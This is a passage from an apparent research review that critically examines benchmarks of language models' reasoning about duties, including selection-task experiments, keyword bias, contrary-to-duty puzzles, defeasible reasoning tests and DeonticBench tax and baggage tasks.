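| Qwen3 14B (reasoning) | 97.5 | 52.5 | 45.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 67.5 | 40.0 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5 | 38.8 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2 | 21.2 | 15.0 |
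| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 | 12.5 | 5.0 |

Every model did worse on descriptive rules, even with solved examples or chain-of-thought prompts. The paper's text gives differences of 5.0 to 41.2 points, but its table lists a 45-point difference for Qwen3 14B, so 41.2 is too low.

Three of the four reasoning models made almost no mistakes about duties. The exception, gpt-oss-20b, rose from 67.5% to 91.2% after seeing one solved example of each kind of rule. Chain-of-thought prompts had mixed effects on the ordinary models, raising Llama 3.3 70B's score on duties by 21 points but lowering the scores of Gemma 3 12B and 27B by 15 points each.

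### Other differences between the two sets of rules

Abe and colleagues conclude that models, like people, reason better about duties than about descriptive rules. But their descriptive rules pair things at random, while a duty such as a nurse's to wear gloves when handling blood has an obvious reason. Models could do better on the rules about duties because those rules are realistic and not because they state duties.

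This objection is weaker than it first seems, because several of the duties are arbitrary too. One requires a visitor to enter a room if the lamp is on. Another requires a lawyer to file a document if the car is not in front of the building. Both rules concern people's actions, but nobody would guess the required action from the condition. Comparing a model's scores on the sensible and arbitrary duties would show how much realism matters. Psychologists also have an abstract version of the task with deontic wording, which Martín and Valiña describe as standard in *Deontic Reasoning and Wason´s Selection Task*. With it, researchers could add "must" to a rule about cards without changing the subject matter.

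In an earlier experiment, *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models*, Seals and Shalin (2023) separated some of these factors by writing matched sets of rules that were social or non-social, and familiar or unfamiliar. For example, a rule that drivers must have a licence is social and familiar, while a rule that they must have a book bag is social and unfamiliar. The models did better on social rules, and familiarity made no detectable difference. The word "must" cannot explain this result, since some non-social rules also contained it. However, the four main models had only about 7 billion parameters each and solved roughly 30% of the social problems, so the finding may not apply to models that solve nearly all of them.

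#### What is on the back of the card

The instructions also differ. Wason's participants knew that every card had a letter on one side and a number on the other, but the sample prompt in Abe and colleagues' paper omits this information. It contains the rule, a list of the four visible sides and a question about which cards to flip.

For some descriptive rules, the answer depends on whether a card may have numbers on both sides. Take the rule about multiples of 3, with cards showing 9, 11, a violin and a bicycle. The expected answer is to turn the 9 and the bicycle. But if a card may have numbers on both sides, the 11 needs turning too, because a 9 behind it would break the rule.

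Under another rule, a card that does not show a musical note must not have a word for a feeling on the other side. The cards show a note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast", and the expected answer is the percent sign and "Sad". But the "Fast" card does not show a musical note either, so on a literal reading it must also be checked for a feeling word. Both gpt-oss models chose the percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast". This is the correct answer to the question as worded, although Abe and colleagues mark it as an error that is hard to interpret.

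The same reading mostly predicts when models choose extra cards. If it is right, models should add the card that fails the first half of the rule when neither half contains a negation. The four reasoning models did this in 10% to 40% of such descriptive problems, and in at most 10% of the others. Models should also add the card that satisfies the second half when both halves are negated. The four models did this in 45% to 60% of those problems, but in at most 10% of problems where the first half was positive. These two kinds of extra card account for at least 17 of gpt-oss-120b's 24 wrong answers on descriptive rules.

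Rules about duties rarely leave room for this reading, because nobody expects a card to have the weather on both sides. So much of the gap between duties and descriptions may come from incomplete instructions for the strongest models, but that can't be the whole explanation for weaker ones. On descriptive rules without negation, Gemma 3 27B made the classic human mistake, choosing the violin or its equivalent 90% of the time and never choosing the bicycle. On duties of the same form, it chose the card that could reveal a violation 75% of the time, so the kind of rule did matter for this model at least.

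### Matching the words or confirming the rule

Wason thought that people choose the wrong cards because of confirmation bias, meaning that they look for cases that fit the rule. Jonathan Evans later proposed matching bias, in which people choose the cards that the rule mentions and ignore any "not". For a rule without negation, both biases lead to the same two cards. Negated rules separate them, as the rules about the lamp and the visitor illustrate:

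| Rule | Correct cards | Confirmation bias predicts | Matching bias predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the lamp is on, the visitor must enter. | On, stays out | On, enters | On, enters |
| If the lamp is on, the visitor must not enter. | On, enters | On, stays out | On, enters |
| If the lamp is not on, the visitor must enter. | Off, stays out | Off, enters | On, enters |
| If the lamp is not on, the visitor must not enter. | Off, enters | Off, stays out | On, enters |

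Matching bias happens to give the right answer in the second row, so a person who ignores "not" will appear to reason well about prohibitions with a positive condition.

The results for gpt-oss-20b fit matching bias better than confirmation bias. When the rule required an action and the condition was positive, the model chose the card that could reveal a violation 55% of the time. When the rule prohibited the action, it did so 95% of the time. It chose the card that shows compliance in only 5% of cases for prohibitions, whereas confirmation bias predicts that it would keep choosing that card. Llama 3.3 70B and OLMo 2 32B show a stronger version of the same pattern for the second half of the rule.

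The evidence is weaker for the first half. Gemma 3 12B tended to choose cards that did not match the words in the rule there, the opposite of matching bias. gpt-oss-120b and the Qwen3 models made so few errors about duties that there is hardly any bias to explain. Their errors on descriptive rules also go against matching bias, which Abe and colleagues note as an exception. The missing information about the backs of the cards could explain that exception, because it leads models to choose two extra cards that the rule does not name.

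Older models behaved differently. Lampinen and colleagues required people and models to choose exactly two cards. Both did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, but people made more matching errors, while models more often chose the card that did not satisfy the first half of the rule. This difference is a reason not to infer from similar accuracy that models and people solve the task in the same way, although the type of error also depended somewhat on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

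Research suggests that people match when they answer quickly. According to a meta-analysis of 228 experiments, summarised in *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018), people select cards that match the rule when they rely on intuition, and possible counterexamples when they deliberate. However, gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers and still matched, so deliberation may not be enough to explain the other reasoning models' high scores. Some models may also have learned the solution from textbooks, since the puzzle is famous.

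### A passport rule in three languages

Commercial models did well on a similar problem in August 2025. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) asked 169 people and three models how an airline agent should enforce a rule that passengers flying abroad must present a passport. The correct answer is to check the passenger flying to London and the one presenting only an identity card. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right every time and GPT-4o was right in 49 of 58 attempts. The published count and percentage for Claude Sonnet 4 disagree, so its score was either 93% or 98%.

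Only 19% of the English-speaking participants answered correctly, far below the usual figure for social rules. The answer options may partly explain the low score. One was to check that the passenger flying to Boston had presented an identity card, which real airline staff would do, although the stated rule does not require it.

GPT-4o scored 88% on the problem in Hebrew but 45% on the same problem in Russian. The logic and the rule were the same, so the model handled equivalent questions unequally. However, this result comes from only one problem, repeated many times, and the other two models did at least as well in Russian as in Hebrew. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared conditional reasoning in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish and found that language mattered little, while the choice of model mattered a great deal.

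### Adding "must" to a sentence

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, studied how language models judge whether a sentence expresses an obligation. They took ordinary sentences such as "I put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake after her run", inserted "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to", and asked six models whether each sentence "is deontic".

GPT-4o classified 2% of the everyday sentences as obligations in their original form and 98% after words such as "must" or "have to" were added. For the other models, the share rose from at most 4% to between 54% and 96%. On average, "must" had the largest effect and "have to" the smallest. Park and colleagues conclude that models identify obligations where there are none because they react to keywords instead of context, and call this deontological keyword bias.

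The study used a second set of sentences in which the context suggests a duty. In one, a laboratory technician keeps samples sealed until testing. GPT-4o answered yes to only 6% of these sentences without the added words and to 99% with them. If the model's task was to detect duties, it also missed nearly all the unstated ones.

#### The comparison with people

Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how strongly sentences imply an obligation. Adding "must" raised the average rating for everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.10 and 4.90 out of 5, which suggests that the model relies far more on the word than people do.

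People rated sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, whereas GPT-4o's figures appear to be rescaled yes-or-no answers. Those figures are exactly five times the shares of yes answers in the main experiment (0.02 becomes 0.10, and 0.98 becomes 4.90), and an average of 0.10 is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. The difference affects the averages. If everyone rated a sentence 4, the human average would be 4, but if the same people answered yes or no, they might all say yes, which would be rescaled to 5.

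The people also answered a different question from GPT-4o. They judged whether "the context of the sentence" implied an obligation, while GPT-4o judged whether the sentence was deontic. The human average of 3.33 is still above the middle of the scale, so people also leaned towards seeing an obligation when the sentence contained "must". People and GPT-4o probably do differ, because the human ratings varied a lot and GPT-4o's answers hardly did, but the size of the difference is unknown.

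#### Is a sentence with "must" deontic?

Linguists call a sentence deontic if it is about what someone must or may do, whether or not the claim is true. "I must play with the boy's cars" is deontic, even though nobody has a duty to play with toy cars. "I play with the boy's cars" is not deontic, because it only reports what happens. If GPT-4o used this definition, almost all its answers were correct.

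This reading also explains the model's other results. It explains the 6% because "I keep samples sealed until testing" describes a technician's habit without mentioning a duty. It also explains why GPT-4o said yes to 98% of everyday sentences with phrases such as "must not", because a prohibition is as deontic as a requirement. When Park and colleagues instead used weaker expressions such as "recommend" or "want to", GPT-4o said yes to none of the sentences in either set.

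Park and colleagues asked models whether a sentence is an obligation and, in a stricter version of the question, whether it "mandates compliance in all cases". On the strict version, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Exaone 8B answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without "must". These three models can evidently identify the language of duty without inferring that a strict duty exists.

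The objection does not account for the whole finding. Other models still answered yes more often on the strict version when the sentence contained "must", although no ordinary reading makes playing with toy cars compulsory in all cases. The effect also appeared in the version that asked about an obligation, but the correct answer there is less clear because "this sentence is an obligation" could mean that the sentence states an obligation or that an obligation exists.

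#### Reducing the effect with examples

Park and colleagues reduced the effect without retraining the models by adding two positive and two negative examples to the prompt and telling the models to explain their reasoning. The average share of yes answers fell from 88% to 28% for everyday sentences with "must" and similar words, but stayed at 95% for sentences where the context suggests a duty.

These averages cover six models. The appendix adds a seventh, Exaone, whose recognition of contextual duties fell from 99% to 44% with the same prompt. GPT-4o's share for everyday sentences fell from 62% to 8%. That 62% is well below the 98% in the main experiment, so the prompts or sets of sentences presumably differed.

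The examples probably worked by clarifying the question. One of them labels "Parents should bring flowers to a dinner party" as not obligatory, which shows the model that the word "should" is not enough to make something an obligation. Ozeki and colleagues' solved example about the letter worked similarly. Instructions to reason had much less effect without examples. GPT-4o mini still answered yes to at least 94% of the everyday sentences under all three reasoning prompts that Park and colleagues tried.

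### Changes of wording and changes of meaning

A model that changes its answer when the wording changes is inconsistent only if the meaning has stayed the same. Adding "must" turns A into OA, which is not equivalent to A, because people can break their duties. A model can therefore answer the two sentences differently without violating formal normative consistency.

The negated sentences better test whether GPT-4o's "yes" meant that the speaker really has the duty, as the idea of keyword bias implies. GPT-4o said yes to 98% of the everyday sentences with "must" and to 98% with "must not". If "yes" did mean that, and both versions came from the same sentences, GPT-4o accepted both OA and O¬A for at least 96% of them, contradicting axiom D almost every time. It is much more plausible that the model was classifying sentences, not endorsing duties.

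The matching errors are stronger evidence of inconsistency. "The visitor must not enter" and "the visitor must stay outside" impose the same duty but mention different cards. A model that chooses cards by matching would find the violation with the first wording and miss it with the second. Abe and colleagues did not include such pairs, so this is a prediction from gpt-oss-20b's scores of 95% and 55%, but it would be easy to test.

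Keyword bias would still matter in practice if a model took a user's "must" as proof of a duty. Writing "I must lie to my sister" does not create a duty to lie. The closest test in Park and colleagues' study used 110 stories in which a person cannot easily keep a commitment, such as a volunteer who has a family emergency on the day of a shift. The models judged whether the person was still required to keep the commitment. Adding "must" made little difference to their answers, and the direction of the effect varied.

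## Tests of exceptions and of duties after a violation

No published study appears to have given language models Chisholm's four sentences, or the gentle murder case, and scored their conclusions. The nearest test about duties, which Ozeki and colleagues ran in 2025, covers 19 patterns of inference, none of which involves a broken duty. The models' high scores on factual detachment therefore do not show how they would handle Jones's situation.

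Researchers have done much more work on defeasible reasoning, in which new facts or exceptions can force a reasoner to withdraw a conclusion. Reasoning about broken duties is a different skill, because breaking a duty is not the same as having an exception to it. A model that had only learned to drop general rules in special cases might treat Jones's staying at home as an exception and conclude that he has broken no duty.

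### Rules with exceptions

Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou (2024), in *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o on rules about an imaginary species, such as "if A0000002 is an Arkon, then typically A0000001 is an Arkon". They wrote eight sets of rules and tried each in four versions, varying the correct answer and the order of the statements. GPT-4o got 25 of the 32 right.

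Six of the seven errors came from two sets in which rules conflict. GPT-4o made no errors on a third set, where a priority settled every conflict, but it failed all four versions of the set that had no priorities. Suppose library members may typically borrow books, people with unpaid fines typically may not, and Ann is a member with a fine. If neither rule outranks the other, then under the logic behind the gold labels it follows neither that Ann may borrow books nor that she may not. GPT-4o did not leave such questions undecided.

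The gold labels in the failed set are less certain because its problems chain several conflicts together. In the logic that Tachmazidis and his co-authors used, a claim left undecided by a conflict cannot defeat any other claim. In other defeasible logics, an undecided claim can make the claims it would defeat undecided too, which would change some of the expected answers.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) reports a much larger test of nine models on 900 generated conversations that use invented words such as "Kitylu". In each conversation, the model reads some general rules and judges whether a conclusion follows, then judges again after each new fact. The most informative cases are those where the model has said yes and the next fact defeats the conclusion. On default rules, GPT-5.1 gave the right new answer in only 3.5% of these cases. When the next fact supported its "yes",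 it was right about 97% of the time.

Extended reasoning helped a great deal. With it switched off, Qwen3 32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on supporting facts than on defeating ones. Switching it on reduced the gap to about one point.

In 95.4% of the defeating cases, GPT-5-mini recognised that the new fact weakened the conclusion, but it gave the right new answer in 20.3%. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to give up the initial "yes". However, the models could also answer "unknown", and GPT-5-mini kept its initial answer in only about 2% of the conversations where the correct answer changed. Some of its errors may therefore have been answers of "unknown" where the correct answer was "no". This difference matters for duties because an exception can cancel a duty to do something without creating a duty not to do it.

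The order of the questions also mattered. With the same rules and facts, Gemma 4 31B recognised a weakening fact 97.0% of the time when it was first asked whether the conclusion still followed, but only 26.4% of the time when it was first asked about the fact's effect.

#### Newer models and harder problems

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,440 problems in symbolic notation. Some problems require the model to work out which claims survive once all the arguments for and against them are considered. Others require it to change a set of rules so that a given claim wins or loses. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4% of the problems completely, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 62.9%, and gpt-oss-120b 29.0%. The test did not include Anthropic's models or OpenAI's proprietary ones.

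When Qwen3.5 27B had to judge the status of several claims at once, it averaged 88.7 out of 100 with partial credit but judged them all correctly in only 35.8% of problems. Someone asking which of a contract's duties still apply needs every answer to be right.

Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5 4B, on new problems of the same kind. Its success rate on unseen problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. But its score on Belief-R, which uses ordinary language to test whether models revise earlier conclusions, stayed at about 50%, and it still almost never revised a conclusion when new evidence called for it. Skill with explicit symbolic rules evidently does not guarantee that a model will detect an exception in a conversation.

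#### Exceptions in contracts and other rulebooks

Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LOGicalThought*, used texts closer to real duties: contracts, US tax law, clinical trial reports and the rulebook of the game Dungeons & Dragons. They rewrote statements about these texts in the form "rule unless exception" and asked six models whether the text supports each statement, contradicts it or does neither.

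Their system makes the model write the relevant rules as a logic program before it answers. On statements with exceptions, this raised accuracy by at most 5.5 points over the best ordinary prompt, and on contracts it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On "if-then" statements, the largest gain was 13.2 points. The items test whether a model can recognise a correct description of an exception, not whether it withdraws a conclusion when it learns that the exception applies.

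People can also create exceptions to duties by changing their instructions. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives an example in which Karli says "Do not share my medical records" and later adds that her husband may know her prescriptions, which creates an exception to the ban. In another example, she first says that her health conditions must be shared with her children and later says "Do not share my medical records". Under the paper's rules, the ban cancels the earlier instruction completely, although one could reasonably think the children remain an exception, since specific instructions often override general ones. Olson and colleagues tested their rules on SocialBot, a dialogue agent built on a symbolic architecture, but similar examples would make good test items for language models.

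### Violations without a question about what is owed

Several experiments involve violations but do not test reasoning about what someone ought to do after one. Abe and colleagues' card problems test whether a model can identify where a violation might be found. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) goes further by including a version of its stories in which a bystander punishes both a person who breaks a norm and the onlookers who let it pass. The onlookers' duty to react is a contrary-to-duty obligation, though it falls on different people from the original duty. A direct test would be to ask a model what the onlookers ought to do after someone litters.

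*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) used models to translate Australian rules on how telephone companies handle complaints into a formal logic. The logic can express compensatory duties, which take effect when someone fails to meet another duty, but the instructions to the models mention only obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and the six scoring questions are about translation quality. Two of the logics in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* can represent contrary-to-duty obligations, but the categories of its bioethics dataset do not include them.

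*From Apology to Action* (2026) is about how models behave after doing something wrong. Model agents played a game in which each side could cooperate or defect, and could then apologise. In one version they could also offer compensation at a cost to themselves. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini paid compensation only after exploiting a partner who had cooperated, and not every time. When both sides had defected, they apologised but paid nothing. In the version without compensation, Mistral apologised even after it had cooperated and its partner had defected.

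This is evidence of conduct rather than judgment, because an agent can believe it owes compensation and still decline to pay. Also, defecting breaks a duty only if the players have promised to cooperate or a rule requires them to.

### An illustrative test with Jones

The following test is an illustration, and no results exist for it. A model reads Chisholm's four sentences and answers four questions, where "yes" to any of the first three means that the duty follows from the story and "no" means that it does not:

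1. Ought Jones to go?
2. Ought Jones to tell the neighbours he is coming?
3. Ought Jones not to tell them?
4. Do your first three answers conflict?

The first three answers can form eight profiles:

| Go? | Tell? | Not tell? | Logics that predict these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Ranking of all worlds |
| Yes | No | Yes | Carmo and Jones, with his absence settled; Won's rules and judgments; Chellas's weak logic |
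| No | No | Yes | Constrained input/output logic; answer set programming; default rules that must fit the facts; ranking of only the worlds still available |
| Yes | No | No | Carmo and Jones, with his absence still open |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | SDL, where everything follows from the contradiction |
| No | Yes | No | None of these |
| No | Yes | Yes | None of these |
| No | No | No | None of these |

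The first four profiles differ only in the logic they reflect, so a fair test would accept any of them, together with "no" to the fourth question. In the third row's logics, the first question is about what Jones ought to do *given that he stays away*, so answering "no" does not contradict the story's opening sentence. In Piazza and Sabatini's own version of the story, for example, duties have to be consistent with the facts, so his absence rules out a duty to go. Chellas's logic belongs in the second row because it lacks axiom K. Without K, the duty to go and the duty to tell if he goes do not imply a duty to tell.

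Suppose a model answers "yes" to the first three questions. If it reports a conflict in answer to the fourth, it has run into the same problem as SDL and identified it. If it reports no conflict, its answers are inconsistent on every account, provided that "ought" has the same meaning in both questions about telling. Jones cannot both tell the neighbours and not tell them, so this is a conflict even in a logic that tolerates conflicting duties.

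The last three profiles fail for a different reason. The only sentence that supports a duty to tell is the one about what Jones should do if he goes. Since he does not go, it can support that duty only through his duty to go, so a model that answers "no" to the duty to go has no basis for a duty to tell. If it answers "no" because Jones's absence is settled, then the third sentence applies and he ought not to tell, which also rules out three answers of "no".

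A single story is a weak test. Four of the 16 possible combinations of answers to the four questions are acceptable, so a model that answered at random would give an acceptable combination a quarter of the time. It would give the *same* acceptable combination for two versions of the story only once in 64 attempts.

### Controls for a real experiment

The Jones story appears in encyclopedias and many papers, so a model may recognise it and repeat a published solution. A proper test needs new stories with the same structure. For example, a guard ought to lock a vault, and it ought to be that if she locks it, she hands in the key. If she does not lock it, she ought not to hand in the key. She does not lock it. Test cases could also come from laws. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) mentions a contrary-to-duty structure in the EU's data protection law. The paper also uses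 versions of Chisholm's sentences written for the proof assistant Isabelle, so researchers could use a computer to check what each logic predicts for a new story.

Invented words would guard better against memorised answers, but they would remove context, and according to Saint-Croix and Thomason the meaning of an unconditional "ought" depends on context. Each story should also state whether the person can still meet the first duty, ideally with one version where they can and one where they can't. If a model gives the first profile while Jones can still catch the train and the third after he has missed it, the answers don't contradict each other, because the facts have changed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that different contrary-to-duty paradoxes may need different solutions, so stories should count as equivalent only if they have the same structure and the same relevant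 facts.

The four sentences can appear in 24 orders, and the answers should be the same for all of them. This needs checking because in 2024, on one set of rules without conflicts, GPT-4o answered correctly when the statements were in sequence, but when the statements were shuffled, it confused two names and drew an unsupported conclusion. The prompt should also make clear that Jones's duties all hold at the same time. Otherwise a model might read them as successive instructions, like Karli's, where a later one can cancel an earlier one. Researchers should also vary the order of the questions, because it affected Gemma 4 31B.

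Finally, non-specialists should answer the same four questions as the models, with the same options, which would avoid the mismatch in Park and colleagues' comparison. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) calls Chisholm's sentences "perfectly compatible", and Gupta and colleagues assume that people handle such puzzles easily, but these are specialists' judgments. If people divide between the first and third profiles, neither can serve as the only gold label. Some people will probably give answers that fit no logic, and their share would show whether a model's rate of inconsistency is unusual.

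## Benchmarks that apply written rules to cases

People meet many of their duties in long documents, such as tax codes and airline policies. To find out what they owe, they have to locate the relevant rules and apply them to their own situation. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, tested language models on 6,232 tasks of this kind:

| Part | What the model must work out | All tasks | Hard subset |
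|---|---|---|---|
| Tax computation | How much tax a person owes | 100 | 35 |
| Tax provisions | Whether a claim about a provision is correct | 276 | 30 |
| Baggage fees | The total cost of a ticket and bags | 300 | 80 |
| Immigration appeals | Whether an appeal succeeds | 242 | 28 |
| Housing law | A yes-or-no question about a state's eviction law | 5,314 | 78 |

Both tax parts come from SARA, a dataset described in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020). It contains simplified versions of nine sections of the US tax code and short cases written to go with them. The baggage problems come from *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), which used a script to invent passengers and bags and calculate the fees under American Airlines' rules. The housing questions also existed already, but the immigration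 cases are new and come from real decisions by the US Administrative Appeals Office.

### From a tax statute to an answer

In one case, Alice's husband died in February 2016. In 2017 she maintains the home where she lives with their son, has a gross income of $236,422, and pays six farm workers $5,012 each. The question is how much tax she has to pay for 2017.

A model can answer by translating the statute and the facts into Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for an answer that follows from them. The calculation goes like this:

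1. Under the program's rule, a surviving spouse is someone whose spouse died in one of the previous two years, who has not remarried, and who maintains a home for a dependent. A joint return must also have been possible before the death. Alice qualifies, so she pays the same rates as a married couple filing jointly.
2. Deductions and exemptions reduce her taxable income to $226,422. (The published answer implies that they total $10,000.)
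3. In her bracket, the tax is $35,928.50 plus 36% of income above $140,000, which makes $67,040.42.
4. As an employer she also owes 6% of the $30,072 she paid in wages, or $1,804.32.
5. The total is $68,844.74. The gold label is $68,844, and answers within a dollar count as correct.

The case description does not include whether Alice remarried, but the program contains "not remarried" as a fact because a sensible reader would assume it. The translator therefore has to interpret the description before any formal reasoning starts.

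Every task comes with a reference program written by OpenAI's o3. Dou and colleagues kept the programs that ran and gave the right answer, and asked experts to check a sample. But a program can give the right answer and still misstate the law. In one immigration case, someone had posted a bond promising to produce a foreign national on request, failed to do so, and argued that a defective hearing notice excused the failure. As printed, the program counts the violation as substantial only if the person who posted the bond raises this argument, so it would wrongly clear someone who offered no excuse of a substantial violation. The program still correctly dismisses the appeal, because a separate rule requires the foreign national to have appeared.

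### Three ways of answering

In the direct setting, the model reads the rules and the case and answers in ordinary language. In the zero-shot setting, it has to write a complete Prolog program, which a computer then runs. In the few-shot setting, Dou and colleagues also give it one or two worked Prolog examples. ("Zero-shot" is narrower here than in the studies of basic inferences, where the model simply answered the question.)

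These are the scores of two models on the hard subsets, in %, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Setting | Tax computation | Baggage fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Direct | 33.5 (20.0–48.6) | 37.8 (26.3–48.7) |
| o3 | Zero-shot | 44.4 (28.6–60.0) | 18.5 (10.0–27.5) |
| o3 | Few-shot | 15.2 (2.8–28.5) | 90.8 (83.8–96.3) |
| GPT-5.2 | Direct | 20.7 (8.6–34.3) | 29.9 (20.0–40.0) |
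| GPT-5.2 | Zero-shot | 27.6 (14.3–42.8) | 2.5 (0–6.2) |
| GPT-5.2 | Few-shot | 17.1 (5.7–28.5) | 77.9 (68.8–86.3) |

o3's 44.4% was the best result on tax computation among the eight general-purpose models. With only 35 cases, though, the intervals are so wide that it is unclear whether writing a program helped o3 at all.

The effect of examples on baggage fees is too large to be chance. All the baggage cases use the same policy, so a worked example probably contains most of the program, and the model only has to change the passenger and the bags. A worked tax example may be less useful because it needs to cover only the provisions relevant to its own case. If so, o3's 90.8% with examples shows that it can adapt a correct translation of the rules, and its 18.5% without them is a better guide to whether it can write one itself.

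### How the hard subsets were built

Dou and colleagues ran o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice on every problem, asking for Prolog programs. They marked a problem as potentially hard if at least one of the six attempts failed. Reviewers then removed ambiguous cases. Some of the remaining problems became the hard subset, and the rest went back into the training pool.

Scores on problems chosen in this way are a poor measure of average ability. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme had already tested o3 on all 100 tax computations. It solved 75% of them by writing Prolog without being given examples, compared with 44.4% on the hard subset. On SARA's yes-or-no questions, *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) cites an accuracy of 91.79% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

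The selection of problems also distorts comparisons, because it favours models whose failures were not used to identify hard problems, and direct answers over programs. Dou and colleagues picked the problems partly because GPT-5.2 failed them, which is a simpler explanation than theirs for why GPT-5.1 beat GPT-5.2 on most parts of the benchmark. They infer from this result that better general reasoning does not directly translate into better results here.

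Dou and colleagues score the yes-or-no parts of the hard housing questions with macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on the two possible answers. Guessing would give about 50, but the eight models scored between 17 and 32 when they answered directly, so they must usually have given the opposite of the gold label.

Some labels may be wrong. In a published example, the question is whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court, and the label is "yes". But under the statute supplied with the question, the municipal court is a proper place to start a case in districts where the district court is not operating, so a careful reader could well answer "no". If the hard subset contains many such questions, low scores on it partly measure disagreement with the labels.

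### Wrong answers and abstentions

A tax program that crashes does less harm than one that prints the wrong amount, because the user knows that something went wrong. Dou and colleagues record an "abstention" when a program does not run or a direct answer is unreadable, so the term does not necessarily mean that the model declined to answer. The main scores treat abstentions as errors.

On the hard subsets, a large share of the errors were wrong answers. Models abstained more often when they wrote Prolog and gave more wrong answers when they answered directly. The results of Jurayj and colleagues on the full set of 100 tax cases show the same trade-off:

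| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Direct | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |

Prolog nearly halved the number of wrong answers from GPT-5, but it also reduced the number of correct answers by 23. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether a person can take over the unanswered cases.

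Jurayj and colleagues also gave models a correct translation of the statutes, written by hand, along with the five most similar solved cases. GPT-4.1 then solved 87 cases, up from 39 when it had to translate the statutes itself. When they accepted an answer only if GPT-4.1 also gave the same answer directly, it got 47 right and none wrong, and left 53 unanswered. Much of the difficulty evidently comes from translating the statutes into rules, which people could do once for everyone to use.

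### Training a smaller model

Dou and colleagues tried to improve Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, in three stages. They first trained it to imitate the reference programs, then to prefer those programs to the original model's attempts, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs.

With all three stages, the model's few-shot score on baggage fees rose from 15.9% to 60.4%, but without examples it still solved almost none of the baggage problems. Its score on tax computation stayed below 10% under every combination of training and prompt. The model seems to have become better at adapting programs, but not at writing them from the rules.

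Two details of the training may have limited the gains. The reinforcement learning stage capped responses at 1,024 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), but the reference programs for hard tax cases average 1,236. The two counts divide text differently, but many correct programs would probably still have exceeded the cap. The reward was also unusual, giving 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for a program that ran but gave the wrong answer, and up to 0.2 for a program that failed to run but resembled the reference. This encourages a model to fail visibly instead of giving a wrong answer, which is arguably sensible for tax advice but does not teach it to solve the case.

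### Looking up the statute with tools

In all these experiments the model received the full rules in its prompt. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, instead put them in a file, which the model could search with ordinary command-line tools. It could also run Python code for the arithmetic. The program that connects a model to its tools is called a harness, and the choice of harness mattered a great deal for the hard tax computations (accuracy in %):

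| Model | Direct | Terminus-KIRA harness | Claude Code harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 60 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53 | 77 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 20 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34 | 11 | 37 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that tools help frontier models and harm weaker, open-weight ones. But the largest Qwen3.5 model is also open-weight, and it improved by 24 points with Terminus-KIRA and had the highest score in the table. Differences in size or general ability fit these results better than whether a model is open-weight.

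The smaller models also declined partly because they were slow. Each attempt was limited to 10 minutes, and a timeout counted as an error. With Terminus-KIRA, open-weight models timed out in 24.9% of attempts across the benchmark, compared with 1.7% for proprietary models. Qwen3.5-35B scored slightly higher in Claude Code than when answering directly, so its fall from 34% to 11% is not a general effect of using tools.

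The harness may have helped GPT-5.2 mainly by letting it work in several steps, since the researchers ran both GPT models with extended reasoning switched off. Python may also have prevented arithmetic mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that higher reasoning settings could change the results substantially. The sample is also small, with only 35 cases, so 60% is 21 cases and 11% is four.

Even the direct scores are hard to reproduce. On baggage fees, GPT-5.1 scored 28.4% in the April paper and 86.3% in the June paper, while GPT-5.2 scored 29.9% in April and 2.5% in June. Differences this large suggest that the set-up matters as much as the model.

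### Results with newer models

No one seems to have published DeonticBench scores for the latest models, but newer results exist for similar tasks. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested models on 91 of SARA's tax computations. Qwen3.7-Plus came within 1% of the correct amount in 90.1% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 87.9%, and GPT-5.2, answering without step-by-step reasoning, in 6.6%. GPT-5.2's result is lower than its direct score on DeonticBench's hard subset, probably because it had to return only a number, without showing any working.

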